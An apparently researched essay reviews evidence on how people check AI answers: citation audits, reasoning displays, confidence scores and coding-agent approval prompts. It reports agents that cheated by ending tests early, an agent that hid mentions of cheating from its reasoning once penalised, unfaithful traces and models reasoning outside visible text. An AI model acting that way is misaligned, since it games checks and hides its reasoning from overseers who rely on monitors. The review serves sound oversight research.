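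Depending on the model, between 71 and 96 percent of responses contained at least one flawed citation, but a quick spot check could still miss the flaw. A Claude Sonnet model in the study misrepresented at least one source in 62.9 percent of its responses. It averaged 12.7 citations per response and misrepresented 13.1 percent of its sources, so a reader who opened a single citation at random would have only about a one in eight chance of finding a misrepresentation.

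Readers also can't tell from the answer itself which citations to check. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, and between 80 and 100 percent of those citations misrepresented the page. Bad citations can therefore accompany a conclusion that good sources support, so the audits do not measure how often readers end up misinformed.

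An AI system may cite a page that neither it nor the reader has opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models opened between 9 and 30 percent of the pages they cited, depending on the model and the set of questions. Two Anthropic models fetched the full text of fewer than 4 percent. Models also receive some text from each page with their search results, so they may have read more than these figures suggest.

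### Courts and research papers

Checking a citation is plainly worthwhile for some professionals. A lawyer who cites a judgment has a duty to the court and can quickly look the judgment up in a legal database. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case mentioned earlier, the airline's lawyers could not find several decisions that the other side had cited, because ChatGPT had invented them. One of the lawyers responsible had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and its answer was yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

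The practice continued after the case. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, had recorded more than 500 worldwide by late 2025. Many involved people representing themselves. The total can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings include citations from AI systems, and it leaves out inventions that no judge noticed. Courts are unusually good at exposing invented citations, because the opposing side has a strong incentive to look them up.

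No opposing side checks the citations in an academic paper. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked the reference lists of 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and flagged 2,530 references it could not match. A team of 16 then spent about a month examining these by hand and found invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07 percent. About four fifths of the invalid references were to works the team could not trace, and the rest had wrong details.

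The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Xu and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause. AI cannot explain all the invalid references, since some appeared before ChatGPT existed. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, apparently because authors copied it from the "cite" button on a popular reviewing website without checking it.

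Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of these, 41.5 percent said they copied and pasted reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 respondents who used AI tools, 17.3 percent said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Thirty reviewers are too few for a precise estimate, and the survey's self-reports are not very consistent, since 86.7 percent reported verifying references in answer to another question. Most respondents (91.5 percent) held authors responsible for the accuracy of citations.

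Reviewers have an understandable reason not to look up references. The papers had about 39 references each, and about one paper in 93 contained an invalid one, so a reviewer who looked up every reference would check about 3,600 for each affected paper. Software can do most of this searching, and 70.2 percent of respondents strongly supported automatic checks when authors submit a paper. But software that matches titles finds only references to works that don't exist. Someone still has to read the real ones to learn whether they support the sentences that cite them.

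## Displayed reasoning and what readers get from it

A reasoning display lets readers check an answer within the chat, whereas a citation sends them to another page. The display shows the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. Writing out these steps improves the models' results on hard problems. As *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes, recent models enclose the trace in special markers that separate it from the answer, so a product can easily show, shorten or hide it.

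Products differ in how they display a model's reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 shows its full trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down that users can expand. According to a user's blog post, *the text in claude codes extended thinking*, developers who connect to Claude directly also get a summary and need an enterprise agreement to see the full text.

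There seems to be no published figure for how often users open a reasoning display. The closest evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which began hiding its thinking by default in early 2026. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that the company hid it "since most people don't look at it", but gave no number. Cherny also gave a second reason, that Claude Code responds faster when it doesn't have to produce summaries.

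Some users replied that they did look at the thinking. One would stop Claude when its thinking went in the wrong direction, and another often noticed from the text that they had left out an instruction. People who join a discussion about hidden thinking are probably more interested in it than most, so we can't tell from their replies how common the habit is. Most experiments on reasoning displays measure the effects of reading, not how often people choose to read, because they give people the text and ask them to judge it.

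### Whether the text matches the computation

A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a faithfulness test that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match the hint, its trace mentioned using the hint only about one time in four. A reply to bcherny quotes Anthropic's figure of 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

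A model's reasoning trace can influence its answer, rather than only rationalize it afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted short pieces of reasoning into the traces of three models, across 45,000 samples. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but when the researchers asked about the influence, the models' replies systematically concealed it. Other work suggests that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore test whether a trace is faithful instead of assuming it is.

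A summary shown to the user may be even further from the computation than the trace is, because it can leave out or smooth over parts of the trace. A display can even have no connection to the answer. The experiment in *Watching AI Think* (2026) used a chatbot with a panel that displayed its "thinking" for five seconds beside a moving animation. A language model wrote a sentence or two for the panel about the chatbot's values, such as empathy or expertise. The instructions for generating the reply were the same whichever values the panel showed. The panel was a false affordance, because a user could learn nothing from it about how the chatbot produced its reply.

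How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to check. A student checking the steps of an algebra solution doesn't need a faithful trace, because a sound mathematical argument supports its conclusion however the model arrived at it. But a bank employee needs one to find out whether an applicant's address influenced a loan recommendation. If the text never mentions the address, the model may have ignored it or may have used it without the text showing it, and the employee can't tell which by reading.

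### Finding a planted mistake

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly ideal conditions for reading. In it, 125 undergraduates read step-by-step solutions to school maths problems that they could have solved themselves. Each student had unlimited time to judge ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, and had to name the faulty step.

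Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5 percent of them correctly. Students who saw the same steps in one of three interactive forms did better. They judged 80.6 percent correctly with text that had colour-coded numbers and appeared one step at a time, 82.5 percent with a code-like layout, and 85.6 percent with a diagram that had arrows between the quantities. Accuracy at locating the faulty step was 66.1 percent with plain text and 85.2 percent with the diagram. The interactive groups were also a few seconds faster per solution, but that difference could be due to chance.

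The first set of figures, which Zhou and colleagues call error detection rates, also counts students' answers on the one correct solution in each set of ten. Depending on how students did on that solution, readers of plain text caught between 71 and 82 percent of the planted errors. A student who called everything wrong without reading would have scored 90 percent, higher than any group. The scores for locating the error are more informative, because this student would have had to guess among four to seven steps. The statistics call for some caution, because the paper gives an identical overall test result for accuracy, for locating the error and for time, which is hardly possible with real data. The separate comparisons between pairs of formats do differ.

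*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. Fifty participants saw reasoning in six formats, some of it with planted errors. They preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into subproblems, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. They also raised more false alarms on correct reasoning in the preferred formats, which they trusted highly and were less willing to verify.

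The two studies may disagree because they changed different things. The interactive forms in the first study kept the original steps and made it easier to compare each number with the problem. The plans and subproblems in the second reorganised the reasoning, which gives the reader more structure to follow without making any single step easier to check. People's preferences do not reliably indicate whether a format makes steps easier to check or only adds structure.

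### Judging answers that are hard to verify

Outside a classroom, people often ask AI systems about things they couldn't work out themselves. Palod and colleagues imitated this by giving high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The five groups had 25 people each and differed in what accompanied the answer:

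| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments both for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only part of this conclusion. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates was as wide as with two-sided arguments, and overall accuracy was 60.4 percent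 in both groups.

The group that saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 7 points below that of the group that saw only the answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be chance, and two-sided arguments deserve a larger trial.

No group did well. An accuracy of 60.4 percent is about ten points better than chance, and people who saw the full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Participants also misjudged what they could learn from the text. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had already answered, but participants said in 83 percent of cases that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for full traces.

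In a larger experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, 559 people in the United States worked on ten logic problems like those on the LSAT, the law school admission test. A chatbot appeared beside each problem, and participants had to consult it at least once. The researchers chose problems so that the AI got exactly five of the ten right. They predicted that seeing its reasoning would help people do better.

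| Shown to participants | Score out of 10 | Own estimate of score | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Answer with summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The summary raised trust without improving scores. This is the study's cleanest comparison because GPT-5 produced the answers in both groups. The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full trace isn't available, so this group used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. Participants in this group also had to press a button to see the answer. The trace's length, the quality of its writing or the button could each have lowered the score. Participants in all three groups greatly overestimated their scores, and those who described themselves as more careful in monitoring their own thinking overestimated them slightly more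 than others did.

Participants' accounts of how they worked help explain the results. In the full-trace group, 35.3 percent mostly accepted the AI's answers, and another 31.1 percent let its reasoning guide them through the problem. Only 20.8 percent worked out an answer first and then compared it with the AI's, the approach most likely to expose a mistake. One person in ten found the text a burden, including a participant who called the responses "so incredibly long". Raw traces are generally hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated R1's traces as the least comprehensible and most demanding of several kinds of explanation, even though they were the most useful for training other models.

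*LLM4Trust* (2026), a smaller study, does report a clear benefit. Its 20 volunteers answered questions about evaluating trustworthiness roughly 29 percent more accurately when they had a language model's explanations. But people who copy an AI that is usually right will also become more accurate. To show that explanations help people check an AI's answers, an experiment has to include wrong answers and count how many of them people reject.

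### When the reasoning is wrong and the answer is right

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested the opposite combination, a right answer with flawed reasoning. They asked 68 people to accept or reject answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer was no, but the flawed reasoning placed Miami in California before noting that it lies on the Atlantic. Participants accepted the answer 94 percent of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86 percent of the time when it was flawed.

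Accepting these answers was the correct decision, so the 86 percent acceptance rate does not show a failure of oversight. Someone who spotted the mistake about California and knew where Miami is would accept the answer, and so would someone who never read the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, warn that people may assume the reasoning is correct whenever the output looks acceptable. Acceptance rates can't show whether this happened here, but they do show that flawed reasoning led some people to reject a right answer. A closing sentence that expressed confidence or doubt made a larger difference, with acceptance of 96 percent after a confident sentence and 84 percent after a doubtful one.

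The experiment also varied when the reasoning appeared. One group saw it immediately, one after a short delay, and one only after pressing a button. Acceptance was 89, 95 and 88 percent, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. With only about 23 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the third group pressed the button, which would have been a rare measurement of how often people open a reasoning display when they have the choice.

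### Reading that fails as a check

Failure to use the text explains few of the errors that people let through in these experiments, because they had it in front of them and had a reason to judge it. Some may have only skimmed it, especially those who took the AI's answer, but many evidently read it and still missed the errors.

Getting more users to open the reasoning would therefore help only if readers recognise more errors with it than without it. For the exam problems, people rejected 46.0 percent of wrong answers when they had the full trace and 45.8 percent when they had only the answer. At those rates, users would catch almost no additional errors if they all read the trace, though they would accept more of the right answers. Encouraging people to read the reasoning makes more sense for school arithmetic, where they can verify each step.

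Reading displayed reasoning may also lead people to do fewer other checks. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

### Reading by automated monitors

Most safety arguments about visible reasoning depend on an automated monitor reading it, rather than a person. The monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads an AI agent's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 on agents that cheated by ending software tests early so that the tests appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60 percent of these cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95 percent.

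This result is weak evidence about human readers. A monitor can read every trace, while people get bored, and a company can give it the full text even when users see only a summary. Its task is also different, since an agent about to cheat may state its plan plainly, whereas a wrong step in a physics solution looks much like a right one. For the same reasons, the poor results with human readers are weak evidence against monitors.

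Some users have built simple monitors. In a reply to Cherny, one user described a program that scans the thinking of unsupervised Claude agents for certain words. When "pragmatic" appears, the program interrupts the agent and tells it to make the correct fix, because the user had come to associate the word with poor shortcuts. A monitor like this needs access to the thinking text, and Cherny noted that the new default also leaves that text out of the session records on users' machines.

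Monitors depend on faithful reasoning more than a student checking algebra does, because they can catch only what the model writes down. In the same OpenAI research, the researchers penalised another agent during training when its reasoning mentioned cheating. The agent cheated less often but did not stop, and the mentions disappeared from its reasoning. The researchers therefore urged AI companies not to train heavily against models' written reasoning.

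A model can also do more of its work outside the visible text. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it operate outside the sequential thinking typical of reasoning models, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Safety researchers say Astra reasons less in visible text as a result. Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

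## Confidence scores and warnings of uncertainty

A confidence score may be a percentage, a label such as "low confidence" or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". It takes less reading than a reasoning trace, and the reader doesn't have to open anything to see it. Since there is no click to count, a reader counts as using the scores if they check more when scores are low and less when they are high. Someone who checks only low-scored answers is using the scores, even on a day when every score is high and they check nothing, but someone who opens the sources behind 30 percent of answers regardless of score is not.

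A confidence score can help expose an error only by directing overseers to other checks, such as opening a source, so its value depends on whether the incorrect answers get the low scores.

### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that, for example, 80 percent of the answers scored 80 percent are correct. They discriminate if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out that scores can be calibrated without discriminating at all. Their example is a system that is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer a score of 60 percent.

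The table shows, with invented numbers, why this matters for checking. Three systems give the same 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. A reader has time to check 25 answers, starts with those that have the lowest confidence scores, and recognises every error among them.

| System | Scores shown | Errors found in 25 checks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 answers | 5 on average |
| B | 96% on 75 answers (3 wrong), 32% on 25 answers (17 wrong) | 17 |
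| C | 99% on the same 75 answers, 90% on the same 25 | 17 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reader choose which answers to check. System B is also calibrated, and its scores help the reader find 17 of the 20 errors. System C discriminates as well as B but is badly calibrated, because only 8 of the 25 answers it scored at 90 percent are right. A reader who checked those 25 anyway would still find 17 errors, but a reader who decided that 90 percent was good enough would find none.

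The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness as system A's scores, because it is true on average but identical for every answer.

A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half, A gets 0.5, while B and C get about 0.88. Real systems usually do somewhat worse than B on this measure. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found that most values fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

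They also simulated a well-calibrated system with a value of 0.71 that got a quarter of its answers wrong. Withholding enough low-scored answers to cut its error rate to 5 percent would also withhold 52 percent of its right answers. This implies that a reader who wanted an error rate of about 5 percent among unchecked answers would have to check roughly 60 of every 100.

The confidence scores that models state in words or numbers can be especially uninformative. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had three small open-weight models solve maths problems and state their confidence. The models stated a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of responses, and even wrong answers got mostly high scores. Training one of the models with a reward for calibration improved its calibration, but not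 how well its scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding an earlier training stage improved both. These results may not carry over to the largest models.

### What people take a score to mean

Good scores help only readers who understand them. Warren and colleagues, who also ran the YouGov survey described earlier, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about what "confidence" meant. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

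One participant hoped a score would show "how much research I should put in myself", which is the use designers usually intend. Another took high confidence to mean the checking had already happened: "you double-checked, you verified". If a question about medication came back with a score of 85 percent, the first might see a 15 percent chance of error and look the answer up, while the second would see no reason to.

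The same researchers then ran a large experiment. Four of the six authors did the work while at Meta, which has a chatbot of its own and therefore a stake in how such labels should look. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly each studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question concerned the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of six designs:

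- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

The researchers marked answers as high or low confidence without regard to whether they were right. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, high-confidence answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers got 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively, so the confidence label shifted people's judgment about as much as correctness did. Both shifts were small, and even low-confidence answers scored well above the middle of the scale.

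The indicator's design mattered little. Simple labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages. This doesn't necessarily count against percentages, because the best indicator for a wrong answer lowers trust in it.

When participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. This is to be expected, because a person who knows that a dose is wrong no longer needs a confidence label. The result shows little about how indicators work before people know whether an answer is right, which is when they need them.

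People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others and trusted them less, whichever indicator they saw. They may have been more careful because the stakes were higher. But all the medical answers advised the reader to consult a healthcare professional, and there was only one question on each topic. The experiment can't separate caution about medicine from the effect of that advice or of the particular question.

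Most importantly, Warren and colleagues measured opinions. Participants saw a static image with nothing to open, so the experiment couldn't show whether a low score would have led anyone to check more. A 0.15-point difference in ratings could accompany a useful change in checking or no change at all.

### Whether scores change what people check

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) recorded people's actual checks of AI answers and found no clear benefit from showing a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The experiment gave 192 Americans without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or use a search panel beside it, and the software logged both. One group saw no scores. The others saw either a score for the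 whole answer, separate scores for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

The single score did not significantly change how often people clicked links or searched, but with 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest change. Some participants described using the score as intended, including one who wrote, "At around 50%, I had to really dig". The group as a whole also became slightly less confident in its own answers.

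Participants checked less when each reasoning step had a score. The probability that a participant clicked a link on a given question fell from 55.7 to 31.8 percent, and the probability of a web search fell from 34.2 to 24.7 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display as a check in itself and saw less need to look elsewhere. The scores may not be the only cause, because the version with scores also showed the arguments for and against the answer in a diagram, which may have made people feel that they had already seen the evidence.

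Highlighted words did not significantly change checking, but they raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 percent. Readers who see a few words in red may conclude that the rest is reliable.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 percent. The group that checked much less did about as well as the group without scores, so the latter group's extra checks apparently exposed few errors. One participant who described searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results got only half the questions right.

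In another experiment, certainty scores had more effect on whether people accepted an answer than on how they checked it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims of the kind that fact-checkers handle. Each verdict had a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Participants could either use the verdict or "do more research". They used it 62.6 percent of the time when certainty was above 50 percent and 46.5 percent of the time when it was below.

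Choosing "do more research" is a kind of request for a check, so this is some evidence that people use scores. But participants reported relying on the evidence about equally often at both levels of certainty. Many could not have checked more, since 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. So many probably did this because it took little effort and judging the claims was their task.

The experiment also shows how easily a score can mislead. The system judged one claim about windmills to be false "with 31% certainty". The researchers calculated certainty from how the model spread its probability between the two verdicts, so the figure was not the probability that the verdict was right. A reader who took it for that probability would conclude that the claim was more likely true than false, which is the opposite of the system's verdict.

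Phrases of doubt may work differently from numbers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites earlier research in which wording such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to verify an answer themselves. In research reviewed by Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...".

In real conversations, any such effect appears to be slight. Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.10 times as high after answers with hedges or other uncertain wording as after answers without them (the relative risk ratio). The corresponding figure for challenges was 1.04. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users checked hedged answers more (1.08) but challenged them less (0.86), perhaps because a tentative suggestion leaves less to dispute.

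The hedges may not have caused even this small difference. A hard question can lead both the model to hedge and the user to ask for confirmation. The analysis adjusted for topic and answer length but could not adjust for difficulty. On the other hand, the transcripts leave out any web searches that a hedge prompted, which would hide some of the effect.

Hedges may also be too common to guide users. In the same data, 62 percent of the answers from the chatbot Grok contained uncertain wording, and few users will check that many. Yona and colleagues note that if a model hedges every answer equally, its hedges don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, even if they match its overall error rate.

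### Flags on right answers

Low-confidence flags can also make people reject correct answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 people, who answered LSAT logic problems, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. Some participants saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and others saw a fixed reminder to verify the information. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

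| Shown with the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Fixed reminder | 71% | 44% |

Highlighting made people less willing to follow wrong advice. It also appeared to make them less willing to follow right advice, but that 14-point drop was not statistically significant. In a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, highlighting significantly reduced how often people fully adopted good advice, from 47 to 30 percent.

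Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Taken at face value, the figures for the logic problems imply that in 100 cases where the advice contradicts the reader and half of it is right, highlighting prevents nine switches to wrong advice and seven to right advice. If 90 percent of the advice is right, it prevents about two switches to wrong advice and about 13 to right advice. Highlighting would then make sense only if following wrong advice did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a film recommendation.

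The objection is strongest when people can only accept or reject an answer, as in this experiment, where Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources. A reader who looks up a flagged answer can keep it if it is right, and loses only the time spent checking. More accurate flags would waste less of that time because they would mark fewer right answers. Highlighting based on the probability of each word is a crude guide to errors, since a model may split the probability between two words that mean the same thing.

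The fixed reminder did better on the logic problems, even though it was the same for every piece of advice and so could not show which advice was wrong. It may have prompted people to reconsider the problem themselves. But it brought no clear improvement in the bean task, and each participant saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely, which a system can do only if its confidence scores distinguish right advice from wrong.

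## Approval prompts for AI agents

Approval prompts are harder to ignore than confidence scores, so users rarely leave them unused unless they have switched them off. The question is then how much users examine before they answer. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software on the user's computer.

### How a coding agent asks

The user types a request, such as "fix the failing test", and a language model picks a first step. The step may use a built-in tool, such as one for editing files, or it may be a command for the shell, the text interface through which a program can do nearly everything the user can do on that machine. The software around the model, called the harness, checks the step against its rules and then runs it, blocks it or shows the user an approval prompt. The model receives the result and picks the next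 step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that one session can go through hundreds of these rounds.

Products differ in how often they prompt users for approval. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent change any file in the project folder without approval, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot prompted the user first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product originally prompted by default for every file write and shell command.

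A prompt for a shell command typically shows the command and lets the user allow it once, allow it and similar commands in future, or refuse. Allowing similar commands creates a standing rule, and users can also write such rules into a settings file themselves. The most drastic choice is to start the agent in a bypass mode that skips nearly all prompts. Claude Code's option for this includes the words "dangerously skip permissions" in its name.

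Claude Code can also ask for approval of a whole plan. In plan mode, it explores the project and writes up proposed changes without editing the source code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can then send the plan back, approve it and review each edit, or approve it and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The older prompts remain available in manual mode, where a prompt for a shell command may include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode.

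### Approval and bypass rates

The announcement of the new default, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives figures on how people had been handling the prompts:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users approved | 61% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
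| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported an approval rate of 93 percent. By August, the refusal rate had fallen from 7 percent to 3 percent, which can also happen when the agent improves.

Many of the standing rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had rules such as one permitting every Python program. Such rules are about as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost any action. The 62 percent figure is harder to interpret because it combines users who once stopped prompts for a single harmless command with users who always run the agent unchecked.

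Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose that 1 percent of prompts deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer would then approve 99 percent, and someone who approves 97 percent is refusing three times as many prompts as necessary. In general,

approval rate = 1 − [*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*]

where *r* is the share of prompts that deserve refusal, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses. As with the override rate, the total doesn't reveal which prompts people refused. With *r* at 1 percent, the 30 refusals in 1,000 prompts could include all ten dangerous ones or none.

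The approval rate would be strong evidence of poor oversight if dangerous prompts were common. If 10 percent of prompts were dangerous, a user who approved 97 percent of all prompts would approve at least seven of every ten dangerous ones. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but does not estimate how many should be refused.

The rate also covers only prompts that people saw. Standing rules remove many routine commands from the count, and bypass mode removes the users who tolerate prompts least.

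Users sent back 39 percent of plans but refused only 3 percent of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. But sending back a plan is an ordinary part of working on it, and is little evidence that the user saw a danger. Plans are also written in prose and concern the design of the work, which programmers are likely to have opinions about.

### A dangerous command in every session

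A seeded error test avoids this ambiguity. Anthropic paid a research vendor to run one with 1,053 professional testers, who worked with the coding agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed.

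The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It allowed only six of the commands that testers refused.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about two points in either direction. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people, and the later group may have included more people who click through prompts quickly. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared.

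Fatigue does not explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. If they had kept catching commands at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might prevent the later decline, but testers would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

The main objection is that the testers had nothing of their own at risk. They had little reason to worry about a command that wiped a database they didn't own, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do harm. They were also paid to complete a coding session, which gave them a reason to keep it moving. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Nobody knows the net effect, but it would have to be very large for the prompts to be an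 effective safeguard. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half.

A second objection is that Anthropic released the result in the same post that announced a product change the result supports. The post leaves out information that would help readers judge the comparison, including the list of commands and the number of harmless ones that the testers and the classifier refused. That number matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The testers' background is also a little unclear, because the text describes them as professional testers, while the chart's caption, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes them as "paid developers".

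Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier was a better safeguard than constant approval requests, but noted that it still missed 11 percent of the commands. Willison also asked for independent confirmation of the post's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

In March, Anthropic wrote that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and its August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice assumes that reviewers read each command, but few of the 1,053 testers behaved as if they did.

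### What a prompt tells the person reading it

Programmers describe themselves as fairly attentive. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them, and 20.6 percent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that the agent kept asking for similar permissions, "so after that, I stopped caring".

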